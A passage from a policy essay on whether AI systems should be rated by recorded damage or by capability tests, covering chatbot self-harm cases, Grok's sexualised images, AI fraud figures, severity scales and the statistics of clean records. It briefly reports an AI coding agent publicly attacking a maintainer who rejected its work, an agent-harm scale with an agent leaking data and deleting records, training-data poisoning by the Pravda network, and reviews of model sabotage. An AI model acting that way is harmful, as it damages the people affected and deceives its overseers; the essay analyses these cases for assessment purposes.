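These numbers are rough. The team applied one company's data to its competitors, including companion apps that imitate a friend or partner and may behave worse. Undesirable replies are also a poor measure of deaths, since they include failing to discourage someone as well as encouraging them. After allowing for errors in its estimates, the team found only a 59% chance that use had grown while harm per conversation had fallen.

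The most serious cases involve harm to individuals. A 14-year-old died by suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot on the companion service Character.AI. According to the AI Incident Database's *Large language model developers*, the parents of a 15-year-old in Lebanon allege that ChatGPT reinforced their son's suicidal thinking before he died. Courts and investigators may not be able to establish how much a chatbot contributed to such a death.

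The models involved include some of the most capable available to the public, so this harm is more closely tied to frontier AI than the fake nudes are. But capability would have been a misleading guide to it. If OpenAI's tests are a fair indication, its newer, more capable models gave fewer undesirable replies, probably because the company had trained them to handle such conversations better. Total harm may still have risen because many more people were using chatbots.

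The closest frontier threshold is Google's for harmful manipulation, but it covers people who misuse a model to do severe harm to others, so it fits poorly with a chatbot that goes along with a lonely user's despair. Ordinary safety tests can miss the problem too. Jiao and colleagues point out that in the Character.AI case, the relationship could end in harm without any single message breaking a safety rule. A test that might catch this would need to follow simulated conversations over weeks and check whether the chatbot ever directed the user to sources of help.

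### Fraud

The FBI included AI in its annual report on internet crime for the first time in 2026. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) lists 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI in 2025, with losses of $893 million. Those losses were about 4% of the nearly $21 billion reported for all internet crime.

The FBI acknowledged that the AI figures could be too low, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. Victims often can't tell whether a voice or a photograph was fake. Investment scam complaints that mentioned AI accounted for $632 million in losses. But victims lost about $7.3 billion to cryptocurrency investment scams in which the criminal first builds a relationship with the victim, a type of scam the FBI associates with AI-generated media. Reported losses to AI-assisted investment fraud could therefore be anywhere from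 $632 million to more than $7 billion, depending on how often these criminals used AI.

Most victims never complain to the authorities. Mengesha and colleagues cite older surveys in which only about 5% of victims of mass-market fraud did so. But criminals ran the same scams before they had AI tools and would have stolen some of the money anyway. The FBI's figures measure losses in which AI played some part, which could be well above or below the losses that AI added.

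Criminals don't need a frontier model for much of this work. In September, prosecutors in Taipei indicted 57 people over a romance scam that started in 2022 and allegedly used voice-changing software to take at least $28 million from more than 20,000 victims. Some fraudsters do use leading chatbots, but for fairly ordinary tasks. A British man used ChatGPT to forge documents for a fake £154 million takeover bid, hoping to move a company's share price.

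Of the frontier policies discussed earlier, only Meta's clearly names any of these three harms, and the one it names is fraud. Its critical tier required that a model uniquely enable the harm. A model that offered voice cloning would not have met that requirement, because voice cloning was already widely available. A test could have shown that a model can imitate a voice or write a convincing letter, but not how many criminals would use it or how many people would believe them.

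The losses also did not meet California's definition of catastrophic risk, which counts only damage from a single incident. The $893 million came from thousands of separate complaints averaging about $40,000 each.

### Weak systems, and the exception of cyberattacks

Some damage happens because a system isn't capable enough. In 2025, a weapons detector at a school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. Failures, errors and attacks on systems made up 796 of the 1,901 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues matched to company filings. A capability threshold selects the strongest models for closer inspection, so it would never select a product for being unreliable.

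Cyberattacks fit capability thresholds much better. OpenAI and Google both have thresholds for them, and attacks using AI have now been recorded. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to attack large companies and government agencies with little human involvement. A later section covers the 2026 incidents, including the breach at Hugging Face. Even so, Verizon concluded in 2026 that AI mainly helped criminals automate known techniques and use them on a larger scale.

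### What an empty record can mean

These records include no mass-casualty biological attack carried out with AI's help, and none of Atherton's ten groups concerns biological weapons. The closest entries are allegations and reports that people consulted ChatGPT when planning smaller attacks, such as a shooting at Florida State University and a stabbing at a Finnish school that injured three pupils.

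There are at least four possible reasons for the lack of biological attacks, and each should leave different evidence elsewhere.

| Possible reason | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The risk is low | In realistic laboratory trials, novices with AI do no better than novices without it |
| Safeguards are working | Company logs show serious attempts that failed because the safeguards blocked them |
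| Few people have tried | Companies and police find few attempts, even with poorly guarded models |
| Too little time has passed | Trials show that AI gives real help, but capable models have been available only briefly |

There is not enough evidence to choose between these explanations. Claude Opus 4's result in Anthropic's uplift trial is some evidence that models can help, though the trial tested only plans. The public has had access to that model only since May 2025, and always with safeguards in place.

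Time matters a great deal when attacks are rare. In the earlier invented example with 20 serious attackers a year, the model added one attack about every five and a half years without safeguards, or every 55 years with strong ones. In either case the most likely result for the first year is no attack, so a clean first year would tell an assessor almost nothing about whether the safeguards were needed. (A later section works through the statistics.)

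Some incidents may also be missing from the public record. Failed attackers rarely come forward, and Mengesha and colleagues note that governments may keep terrorism-related incidents secret for national security reasons. Companies could help by publishing how many serious attempts to get help with biological weapons they block each year, much as Anthropic shared its count of hackers. A high count would make safeguards look more important, but a low count could mean either few attempts or poor detection.

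### Neglected harms or a different class of harm?

On one reading of this evidence, frontier safety policies neglect the harm that is happening now. Companies run expensive tests for attacks that have no known victims, while fake nudes, bad advice to suicidal people and fraud affect very large numbers of people. Some of the missing checks would have been cheap. Ziosi and colleagues found that most organisations don't systematically list how people could misuse their systems. For an image generator, undressing people in photographs would have been an obvious item on such a list.

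Investor filings show a similar gap. In half of the incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues examined, the company had not disclosed that type of risk before the incident or in its next filing. Companies had disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of incidents involving system failures, but for only 2% of those involving harms to society such as disinformation. The researchers suggest that companies disclose the harms that may cost them money. But disclosure has improved quickly for some other harms, including discrimination and toxic content.

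The other reading is that the policies were written for catastrophes, so it's unfair to fault a biological weapons threshold for failing to predict fake nudes. With more frequent harms, a company can learn from early cases and limit later ones, as X did when it restricted Grok's image editing and OpenAI did when it improved ChatGPT's replies. A pandemic might not leave time for that, so precautions shouldn't wait for a record of damage. On this view, the policies are meant to keep that record empty.

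This second reading is right about the thresholds' purpose, but it doesn't explain why companies have no comparable rules for common harms. Consumer law and the EU's new ban can fill part of the gap, though usually after many people have been hurt. Companies are often better placed to act first. xAI published its risk framework about four months before the flood of images from Grok, but the catastrophes described in it gave the company no reason to check what its image editor would do with a stranger's photograph.

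## How could recorded damage be turned into a rating?

A regulator that wanted to rate the damage Grok did around New Year 2026 would start with a count, such as the estimate of 3 million sexualised images. It would then have to define the harm, judge how severe it was, work out how much of it Grok added, and allow for how much people used the image editor. It would also have to decide whether the rating applies to the underlying model, the chatbot, or the way X offered it to the public.

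### Deciding what counts as one harm

The grade can change depending only on whether losses are rated per complaint or in total. The AI-related complaints that the FBI recorded for 2025 had an average loss of about $40,000, which is level 2, or minor, on the five-level severity scale set out below. Their combined loss of $893 million is level 4, or severe.

In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) ran ten documented incidents through a procedure for deciding which need an international response. One involved Grok, whose users were making about 6,700 abusive images an hour at the peak. A single image might reach only level 2 or 3, below the procedure's threshold of level 4, so the team assessed incidents together if they had the same root cause and happened within a set period. EU rules already require financial firms to group related computer failures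 this way.

Grouping suits a burst of harm with a common cause better than continuous harm, such as the distress of people whose delusions a chatbot reinforces. A rule that responded to any continuous harm would always be in effect. Gomez and colleagues suggest copying banks, which compare fraud losses with a normal level and act when the losses rise too far above it. AI companies would first all have to measure the same thing. OpenAI reports signs of psychosis, mania and suicidal thinking among its users, while Anthropic reports "disempowerment potential", and these measures only partly overlap.

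An assessor also needs a rule for near misses. An older severity scale in the AI Incident Database put people who were almost killed in the same category as people who died. It would be clearer to grade actual and potential harm separately. For example, security researchers took under three minutes to get into an exposed database containing 1.5 million access tokens at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents. Gomez and colleagues graded the actual harm at 2 or 3 and the potential harm at 4 or 5. A damage rating should use the grade for actual harm and show the potential grade beside it as a warning.

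### Severity scales for AI incidents

Several recent scales build on *Adding structure to AI Harm*, a 2023 framework from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. It separates tangible harm, such as injury or lost money, from intangible harm that nobody can observe directly, such as a loss of privacy. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes how the MIT AI Incident Tracker turned these categories into a severity scale for ten types of harm.

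The tracker uses a language model to summarise the harms described in news reports. The model then rates the harms in a separate step that leaves out the reports' commentary, because including it had led to mistakes. Spot checks suggested that about 20% of incidents had a rating one or two points away from a human's. A two-point error is large, since for physical harm it is the difference between injuries without any deaths and mass casualties.

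Using AI raters doesn't remove the disagreement between experts described earlier. The MIT AI Risk Initiative found that several models matched the reviewers' agreed severity ratings at least as well as the two reviewers had matched each other, but the match between the reviewers was poor.

Other scales differ in what they measure and how they combine the measurements. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) adapts a scale for road crashes and gives each level a numerical weight, so that incidents can be added up. Of the self-driving vehicle incidents it covers, 96% were negligible or minor, and three were "substantial", with a weight of 10. Raising that weight to 100 would add 270 points to the total for the same incidents.

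*AI Harmonics* (2025) avoids choosing such weights by using only the order of the levels. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) also treats the tracker's ratings as an order, and keeps direct harm separate from indirect harm. Using only the order is safer because the scale doesn't define level 4 as twice as bad as level 2. But an assessor then can't add or average the levels, so it is hard to compare one serious incident with fifty small ones.

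*Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) uses an AI agent's logs to grade the agent's worst action. At level 0, the agent does only what the user asked. At level 6, its actions escalate, for example when it sends private content to an outside address and then deletes the record. The grade is easy to reproduce from the logs, but it measures the agent's conduct rather than the damage, and the same leaked email could do trivial harm to one company and ruin another.

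### Deaths, money, privacy and politics on one scale

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) adapted the tracker's scale for a survey in which 272 experts forecast the harm from 24 AI risks. Four of the adapted scale's ten types of harm show how its levels correspond across types.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Privacy | Democracy |
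|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most a contained breach of basic data | At most slight irregularities |
| 2 Minor | Worse injuries, no deaths | $10,000–$1 million | Identifiable data on up to 1,000 people | Election interference |
| 3 Substantial | 1–99 casualties | $1 million–$100 million | Identifiable data on up to 1 million people | Systematic voter suppression |
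| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million–$10 billion | More than 1 million people, or widespread surveillance | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5 Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Total surveillance state | Global collapse of democracy |

The rows imply an inconsistent price for human life. At the top of level 3, 99 casualties are in the same row as a loss of $100 million, or about $1 million per casualty. At the top of level 4, a million deaths are in the same row as a loss of $10 billion, or $10,000 per death. Election interference is also in the same row as a serious injury.

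Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the levels may not be equivalent. They suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might belong beside more than 100 million deaths instead of more than 1 million. They also raised the catastrophic threshold for money from $10 billion to $100 billion after people testing the survey found it too low. The top of level 4 stayed at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion has no level. This matters less for a survey about broad priorities than it would for a rule with legal consequences.

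Mylius claims no equivalence between types of harm, and I think a damage rating should likewise grade each type separately. Deaths and money could share a scale if someone with the authority set an exchange rate, but privacy and political harm have no agreed units. Ziosi and colleagues point out that risk management standards don't require a single value, and that one score can give a false sense of precision, especially in comparisons between different kinds of risk.

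Grading each category separately still does not settle how to rate harm that is moderately bad in several ways. When Gomez and colleagues compared Grok's images with the written descriptions of each level, the incident reached level 3 in several categories but level 4 in none, and the scale had no way to combine them. Elsewhere in the paper, they put the images as a whole at level 4 or 5. The written descriptions did not cover humiliation or emotional distress well, so the higher grade was based on judgement. They also propose a higher grade when the victims are especially vulnerable, since the same kind of image does different harm if it shows a child.

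### What the nuclear scale grades

Nuclear experts have used a common scale for events since 1990. *The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (2009), from the International Atomic Energy Agency, describes seven levels, each intended to be about ten times as severe as the one below. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents and levels 4 to 7 are accidents. A single death from radiation is level 4, the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 is level 5, and Chernobyl is level 7.

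Assessors grade an event in three areas and use the highest grade. The areas are its effects on people and the environment, the failure of barriers and controls inside the facility, and the loss of "defence in depth", meaning the layers of protection that stop a fault from becoming an accident. An event that damages only those layers can't be graded above 3, however close it came to disaster, so the scale includes near misses but doesn't rank them above real accidents.

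The criteria for large releases use the amount of radioactive material that escaped instead of the dose people received, because a prompt evacuation can keep doses low even after a severe accident. Assessors convert each radioactive substance into an equivalent amount of iodine-131.

An AI scale could borrow part of this method. The number of abusive images a product generates is like a radioactive release, and the suffering of the people depicted is like the radiation dose people receive. If moderators deleted the images within minutes, the suffering might be much smaller, but the product would have failed just as badly. Companies can also count outputs more easily than they can measure distress. But AI harms have no common unit like iodine-131, because nobody knows how many scam letters do as much harm as one fake nude.

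The IAEA warns against using the nuclear scale to compare the safety of facilities, organisations or countries. Countries report minor events differently, and serious events are too few, and vary too much from year to year, to support a comparison. *The Use of the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)* (IAEA, 2014) also advises against using a rating to decide on an emergency response, since assessors rate events afterwards. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission doesn't require the companies it licenses to classify events on the scale.

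The nuclear scale helps the public understand an event, but it isn't used to decide which reactors may run. A damage-based tier for an AI system would be used for that kind of decision, so it would need a stronger justification. Rating a system by the grade of a past event makes sense only if the event helps predict what the system will do next. To show that it does, an assessor needs evidence that the system contributed to the harm, that the harm was more than bad luck given how much people used the system, and that the fault is still there.

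### How much of the harm the AI added

A record of all losses involving AI can overstate how much the AI contributed. Suppose criminals telephone 100,000 people using an AI copy of a relative's voice and ask each for $1,000. 3% pay, whereas 2% would have paid if the callers had used an ordinary voice. The scam takes $3 million from 3,000 victims, but the AI added only 1,000 of those victims and $1 million of the losses, so recording the full amount would overstate its contribution threefold.

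In this invented case, nobody could say which 1,000 people would otherwise have kept their money. Gomez and colleagues found the same difficulty with psychological harm, because nobody can tell from a single conversation whether the person would have suffered without the chatbot. Researchers may still be able to estimate the added harm across a large group if they can find a similar group that did not use the AI. For single cases, Gomez and colleagues state how confident they are about the AI's role. They discarded an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin, because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved and the accused already knew some toxicology.

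Attribution is harder when several models take part. If one model writes the scam script, another translates it and a third copies the voice, attributing the full $1 million loss to each would bring the recorded total to $3 million. Splitting the loss equally would avoid this but would be arbitrary, since the scam might have failed without the copied voice, while dozens of tools could have done the translation. It would be better to record the loss once and list what each system did. The editorial guide of the AI Incident Database has a similar field for "implicated systems", which can include models, products and platforms.

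Models can also be linked through their training data. The Pravda network, a group of more than 280 websites tied to Russian military intelligence, planted false stories so that AI developers would collect them as training data. An audit found that ten major chatbots repeated the network's narratives 33% of the time. Gomez and colleagues note that intelligence agencies, journalists and independent auditors uncovered the wider campaign, and that even complete data from every AI developer would not have revealed it.

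The original developer of an open-weight model usually has no logs from modified versions, because other people run them on their own computers. Investigators might find a copy on a seized machine or a watermark (an identifying pattern) in its outputs. Ziosi and colleagues say researchers still need to work out how to standardise such tools and balance them against privacy. Someone who controls the weights may be able to remove the watermark. If one altered copy does harm, that harm counts mainly against the copy and the person who altered it. But if many people can cause the same harm after inexpensive changes to the same original, this is evidence about the decision to publish the weights.

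Human intent also complicates a rating. The nuclear scale excludes malicious acts, but an AI scale that did so would leave out most fraud and sexual deepfakes. Gomez and colleagues ignore intent when deciding whether to escalate an incident, because responders seldom know it early on. This makes sense for grading severity, since a victim's loss is the same either way. Intent matters more when choosing a repair, because a chatbot that volunteers dangerous advice has a different fault from one that a determined criminal has tricked into giving it.

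| Question | Useful evidence | Who is likely to hold it |
|---|---|---|
| What would have happened without the AI? | Losses or injuries in a similar group without it, and case files for individual deaths | Banks, police, health researchers, courts |
| Which models took part? | Logs from each model and from the software connecting them | Several companies, and sometimes only the attacker |
| Was it a modified open-weight model? | The model file, or identifying marks in its outputs | The user, police, hosting companies |
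| What did the user intend? | Full conversations, other messages and testimony | AI companies, police, courts |

Gomez and colleagues argue that developers are often the only ones who can see an early warning, yet have the least institutional incentive to report it. Developers may also never learn whether anyone was hurt. Mandatory reporting would help to connect early warnings with records of harm, but some incidents would still not be traced to a model. When an AI coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work, nobody identified its operator or the underlying model, so the incident can count towards a total for AI agents but not towards any model's rating.

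### How the denominator decides the ranking

Even with perfect attribution, an assessor has to decide how to adjust for exposure. In this invented example, model A is a popular general assistant and model B is a small companion app for people in distress. A has caused 20 severe harms in one billion sessions, and B has caused one in one million. All the harms occurred in sessions where the user mentioned suicide or self-harm. A had 100,000 such sessions and B had 50,000.

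| Measure | Model A | Model B | Which looks worse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total severe harms | 20 | 1 | A, by 20 times |
| Severe harms per million sessions | 0.02 | 1 | B, by 50 times |
| Severe harms per 100,000 sessions mentioning suicide or self-harm | 20 | 2 | A, by 10 times |

All three rows are correct. The total shows where most of the victims are, so it would matter to a health agency with a limited budget. The rate per session is more useful for predicting what would happen if B grew as large as A and kept the same kinds of users. At its present rate, B would then cause 1,000 severe harms. The last row is the fairest comparison of how the models handle a dangerous conversation, because B's users are far more likely to start one.

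B's rate is also very uncertain because it depends on a single event. If B were as safe per session as A, it would have about a 2% chance of causing at least one severe harm in a million sessions. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation if B is the only app examined. But among 100 apps of B's size that were all as safe as A, about two would have caused a severe harm, and each would look at least 50 times worse than A. A regulator that searched the whole market for the highest rates would therefore pick out some unlucky small products. It should treat one event as a reason to investigate, and wait for more evidence before assigning a tier.

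Mengesha and colleagues distinguish total harm from harm per use. They call a trend "escalating" if harm per use is rising and use is not falling, and "mitigating" if use is growing while harm per use is falling. Their best estimate for chatbots and self-harm was "mitigating", even though the number of conversations with undesirable replies had risen about 1.7-fold. The label can't replace a severity grade because it describes the direction of change, not how much harm remains.

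Deliberate misuse is harder to adjust for because attackers don't report their attempts. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trends for cyberattacks or deepfake scams. For voice-cloning fraud, they had to divide by the number of people criminals might target, though the number actually targeted would have been more useful. Even for ordinary use, outsiders depend on the companies for the denominator. Ziosi and colleagues report that some developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, have published broad usage statistics but that disclosure is limited overall.

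For every rated system, I would publish the total recorded damage and at least one rate, chosen before seeing the results. For chatbots and self-harm, the rate should be based on the number of conversations in which the risk of self-harm arises, if companies will provide that count. Dividing by all sessions would let a company make a bad record look better by including millions of requests for recipes and homework help.

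### Whose record is it?

The rating should apply to the narrowest thing that contains the fault. If one hospital connects a chatbot to the wrong patient records, the rating should apply to that hospital's deployment. If a chatbot fails in the same way for all its customers, the rating should apply to the product. If several products built on the same model fail in the same way despite different safeguards, the fault is probably in the model, and the rating should apply there.

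The damage from Grok's images is best attributed to the product. Other companies' models could also alter photographs, but Grok differed in how X made the feature available and what X failed to block. Attributing the damage to the underlying model would penalise a business that used the model safely for something else. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 share a model but have different safeguards and users, so harm caused by a failure of Fable's safeguards would be weak evidence about Mythos. Evidence that the shared model itself had behaved dangerously should count against both.

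Updates also make recorded damage harder to turn into a rating. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) explain that engineers usually estimate how often equipment fails from the known or modelled failure rates of its parts. This doesn't work well for AI, because a model doesn't divide neatly into parts, and fine-tuning or a new release can change its behaviour. They recommend estimating likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as powers of ten, rather than precisely.

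OpenAI's tests show how misleading an old record can be. On the estimates given earlier, the share of undesirable replies about self-harm fell from 60% in July 2025 to 8% by October, so a rating that carried July's rate forward would have used a figure more than seven times October's. Starting again from zero would also have been wrong, because 8% of a very large number of conversations is still a large number.

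A new version should provisionally keep its predecessor's rating until the company shows what has changed. Waiting for a clean record would often take too long. If the old version caused 10 severe harms in 100 million sessions, it averaged 0.1 per million, so a first million sessions without severe harm would be almost no evidence that the new version is safer. The company could find out sooner by testing the new version on the conversations that went wrong, and on others different enough to show whether a fix works only in the original cases. Outside testers should check the results before anyone lowers the rating.

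A good record shouldn't carry over so readily to a new version, since a more capable model may be able to do harm that its predecessor could not. If the old version remains available, it should keep its own rating, because the repair doesn't help the people still using it.

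## How much warning does each kind of threshold give?

A damage rating can be out of date before anyone assigns it, because the company may have replaced the model by then. A capability rating can also come late, if staff start using a model before testers finish testing it. The amount of warning either threshold gives depends on how long each step takes and how quickly new models appear.

### Two timelines

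A damage-based threshold can be met only after a released product has harmed someone. Somebody has to notice the harm, trace it to the product and report it, and an assessor has to rate it, before the company adds a safeguard. The first victims get no warning, so the threshold can only protect people who might be harmed later.

With a capability threshold, the company trains a model, starts using it internally, tests it, judges the results, adds safeguards and then releases it. If the company finishes each step in time, it can protect the public from the first day of release.

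| Damage-based threshold | Time taken | Capability threshold | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Clock starts | Training | Clock starts |
| Harm | From days to decades | Internal use | Weeks or months before release |
| Detection | 11 months for a gap in Anthropic's filters | Testing | Up to 6 months for GPT-4 |
| Attribution | No general figure, and sometimes never | Judgement | No general figure |
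| Report | Median of 1 day for deepfakes, mean of 170 days for self-driving vehicles | Safeguard | Before release, if the company follows its policy |
| Rating | No figure for AI | Release | A new leading model about every 7 weeks |
| Safeguard | About 2 weeks for Grok's image editor | Outside review | 35 to 159 days after release, in three cases |

Several of these figures come from single cases, so they show what can happen rather than what is typical. They also include ordinary delays only. (The next section deals with deliberate ones.)

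### How long a damage record takes

Some harms are reported quickly. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* found a median gap of one day between a deepfake incident and its report, for incidents since 2021. For self-driving vehicles, the mean gap was 170 days. A few very late reports probably account for much of that mean, since the curve the researchers fitted to the delays implies a median of about 17 days.

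Missing reports are a bigger problem than late ones. California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report every collision within ten days, so the researchers could compare those reports with the AI Incident Database. Between January 2019 and February 2025, the database added at most 4 such incidents in a month, while the state received as many as 22 reports. The correlation between the monthly counts was only 0.12, where 1 would be perfect. Shifting one series by up to six months to allow for late reporting did not produce a significant correlation either.

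A trend can take longer to notice than an incident. Recorded deepfake incidents surged in 2023. After adjusting for press attention and the spread of deepfake software, researchers dated the lasting increase to March 2022, about a year earlier. They could see this only in hindsight, and they measured the software's spread by its popularity on a code-sharing website, which only roughly indicates how much people used it.

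Problems take longest to detect when there is no victim to complain. Anthropic's filters against biological weapons were off for 133 million chats with contractors between May 2025 and April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company held all the relevant records but took eleven months to fix the gap, which it disclosed in August. A damage-based threshold would not have helped unless someone had used the gap to hurt people.

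Outsiders usually learn of incidents later than the company does. In September, Anthropic (2026) published an account of misuse cases from December 2025 to August 2026, so the oldest were about nine months old. The company could have acted on them much sooner. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) notes that incident databases can take days, weeks or months to add a report. Legal deadlines for reporting are shorter, but Mengesha and colleagues point out that neither the EU nor California requires the authorities to publish the reports they receive, so an independent assessor might never see them.

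The last step, adding a safeguard, depends on whether anyone can add one. X restricted Grok about two weeks after the flood of images began. Uber suspended all its self-driving operations immediately after one of its cars killed a pedestrian in 2018. But users had copied the leading deepfake programs thousands of times before any regulator took an interest, and nobody can recall software from anonymous people's computers.

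New models arrive faster than much of this evidence. Epoch AI counts 17 models that took first place on its capability index between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median one held it for about seven weeks. GPT-4 had held the lead for 352 days. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, Opus 4.7 on 16 April, Opus 4.8 on 28 May and Fable 5 on 9 June. If Opus 4.6 had harmed someone on its first day, a report that took 170 days would have appeared in late July, when three newer models were already in use.

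### What a clean record can prove

Suppose a product has caused no harm so far. If the true rate of harm is ε per session, and sessions are independent, the chance that n sessions all pass without harm is (1 − ε)^n. The highest rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − ε)^n = 0.05, which gives ε ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. An assessor therefore needs 30 million sessions without harm to show that harm occurs in fewer than one in 10 million. If harm occurs once, the assessor needs about 47 million sessions.

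A popular chatbot can have 30 million sessions in a day. If none causes harm, the harm rate is probably below one in 10 million per session. But even at that rate, a billion sessions a year would mean 100 harms. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026), a paper on when to let AI agents act without human approval, similarly notes that an agent whose failure rate is at a limit of 0.5% per action has a 99.3% chance of failing at least once in its next 1,000 actions.

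For deliberate attacks, the strength of the evidence from observed damage depends on how many people have seriously tried. In the earlier invented example, 20 people a year attempted a biological attack, and help from the model raised each one's chance of success from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. Showing that the chance is below 1 in 100 would take about 300 failed attempts, or 15 years at that rate. A typical leading model stays in first place for seven weeks, during which fewer than three attempts would occur.

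In the same example, a year without a successful attack is only weak evidence that safeguards work. The chance of such a year is 82% if the model has no safeguards and 96% if it has safeguards that deny help to nine attackers in ten, so it is only about 1.2 times as likely with the safeguards as without them. It would take more than 18 such years in a row for the evidence to favour safeguards over no safeguards by 20 to 1.

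#### When the formula fails

The formula assumes that every session is an independent trial of the same system under the same conditions. AI products break this assumption in several ways.

Companies keep changing their models, and thirty million clean sessions with an old version count towards a new one only if somebody can show that the update did not raise the rate of harm. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) develops statistical certificates of this kind for AI agents, but cautions that they hold only under assumptions that audits do not test. Operating conditions change too. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* explains that a clean record with a human approving each action is evidence about the failure rate under review, not the rate an operator needs to know before removing the human.

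Attackers can also rephrase requests that fail and post working jailbreaks online for others to use. Once a new jailbreak is posted, millions of clean sessions with ordinary users are almost no evidence of how the system will behave in the next thousand sessions, in which people try it.

Finally, the next failure may be of a kind nobody has seen. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) describes a method for estimating an upper limit on the probability of this and updating it as tests proceed, so that a company can stop testing once the limit is low enough. The method assumes that the test inputs are independent and come from one unchanging source. Without further assumptions, nobody can set a useful limit before seeing the results, because there might be so many rare kinds of failure that testers would keep finding new ones.

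#### Why a test can be worth more than a quiet year

The same arithmetic limits what safety tests can show. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers a test of 520 harmful prompts, the size of a well-known public set. Suppose an unsafe model would give a harmful answer to 1% of such prompts and an acceptable model to 0.5%. A test with no harmful answers is then about 14 times as likely from the acceptable model as from the unsafe one. If the rates are 1 in 100,000 and half that, the same result is almost equally likely from either model, so it is practically worthless as evidence. Kaur compared eight sets of tests with this standard and found them adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

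Testers can get much stronger evidence by trying to make the dangerous thing happen. In another of Kaur's hypothetical cases, a team of skilled attackers would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. A single failed campaign is then nine times as likely if the model is safe as if it is unsafe. That is as much evidence as about 4,400 fixed prompts would give for a harm that occurs once in 1,000. Capability tests can therefore reveal a danger that could take decades to appear in a damage record. But interpreting the team's results also requires knowing its success rate against safe models. If that were also 90%, a failure would be no evidence either way.

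### When one rare disaster dominates the expected loss

A clean record is especially misleading if most of the expected harm comes from a single rare event. For example, a hypothetical AI system might cause $99 million of recorded losses every year, mostly through small frauds, and also have a 1% chance each year of contributing to a disaster that costs $100 billion.

| | Yearly figure |
|---|---|
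| Ordinary recorded losses | $99 million |
| Expected cost of the disaster (1% × $100 billion) | $1 billion |
| Total expected loss | $1.099 billion |
| Loss recorded in a year without the disaster | $99 million |

The recorded loss is almost always far from the expected loss, and usually too low. In 99 years out of 100, it is 9% of the expected loss. A ten-year record doesn't help much, because there is a 90% chance that the disaster won't happen in that time. If it does happen, the average recorded loss rises to about $10.1 billion a year, roughly nine times the expected loss.

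A damage-based threshold would then reward the wrong safeguard. Suppose one measure costs $200 million a year and saves an expected $500 million a year by halving the chance of the disaster. The record would almost always show a cost and no benefit. Another measure that cost the same and eliminated every small fraud would look like a great success, although it would cost about twice as much as it saved.

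The example's weak point is the 1% yearly chance of disaster, which no one could confirm from the record. Showing that the chance is below 1% would take about 300 years without a disaster. If the true chance were 1 in 10,000, the disaster would add only $10 million a year to the expected loss, and the record would include nearly all of that loss. An assessor who uses the 1% figure is relying on a threat model and on tests of what the system can do.

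Small incidents sometimes warn of large ones. A series of minor intrusions into power companies, for instance, would be good evidence that a serious attack was possible. But thousands of fraud complaints provide little evidence about whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, because the two crimes involve different skills, attackers and safeguards.

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) argue in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* that companies cannot wait to see severe harms before deciding how to prevent them. Their plan at Google DeepMind is to forecast when models will reach a capability threshold and prepare the safeguards by then. The plan faces what they call an "evidence dilemma", because the work has to begin before there is clear evidence of the dangerous capability. It also assumes that capabilities will not leap far ahead of the computing power and research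 effort put into them. Even if that holds, they think AI could speed up its own development so much that people have very little time to react.

### How capability warnings come late

Capability thresholds are meant to give warning before anyone is hurt, but evidence from 2025 and 2026 shows at least five ways they can fail.

#### Staff use the model before the assessment ends

Companies typically use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible public release, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026). A long gap is good for the public. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) recounts that OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and revisions before it released GPT-4. But a model that can sabotage research or break into networks may be dangerous as soon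 as employees connect it to the company's systems.

Some models are never released, so an assessment tied to release would never cover them. In August, Anthropic revealed that it had an internal model called Model 2, which appeared to be more powerful than its Mythos models, and that it did not plan to release it (Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026)). Anthropic included the model in its regular risk report. The Californian, New York and EU rules described earlier also cover risks from internal use.

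Independent checks come later still. The table shows how long METR took to publish three reviews of Anthropic's reports about its models.

| Model and subject | Model released | METR's review | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, sabotage | 22 May 2025 | 28 October 2025 | 159 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, sabotage | 5 February 2026 | 12 March 2026 | 35 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, automated research | 5 February 2026 | 8 May 2026 | 92 days |

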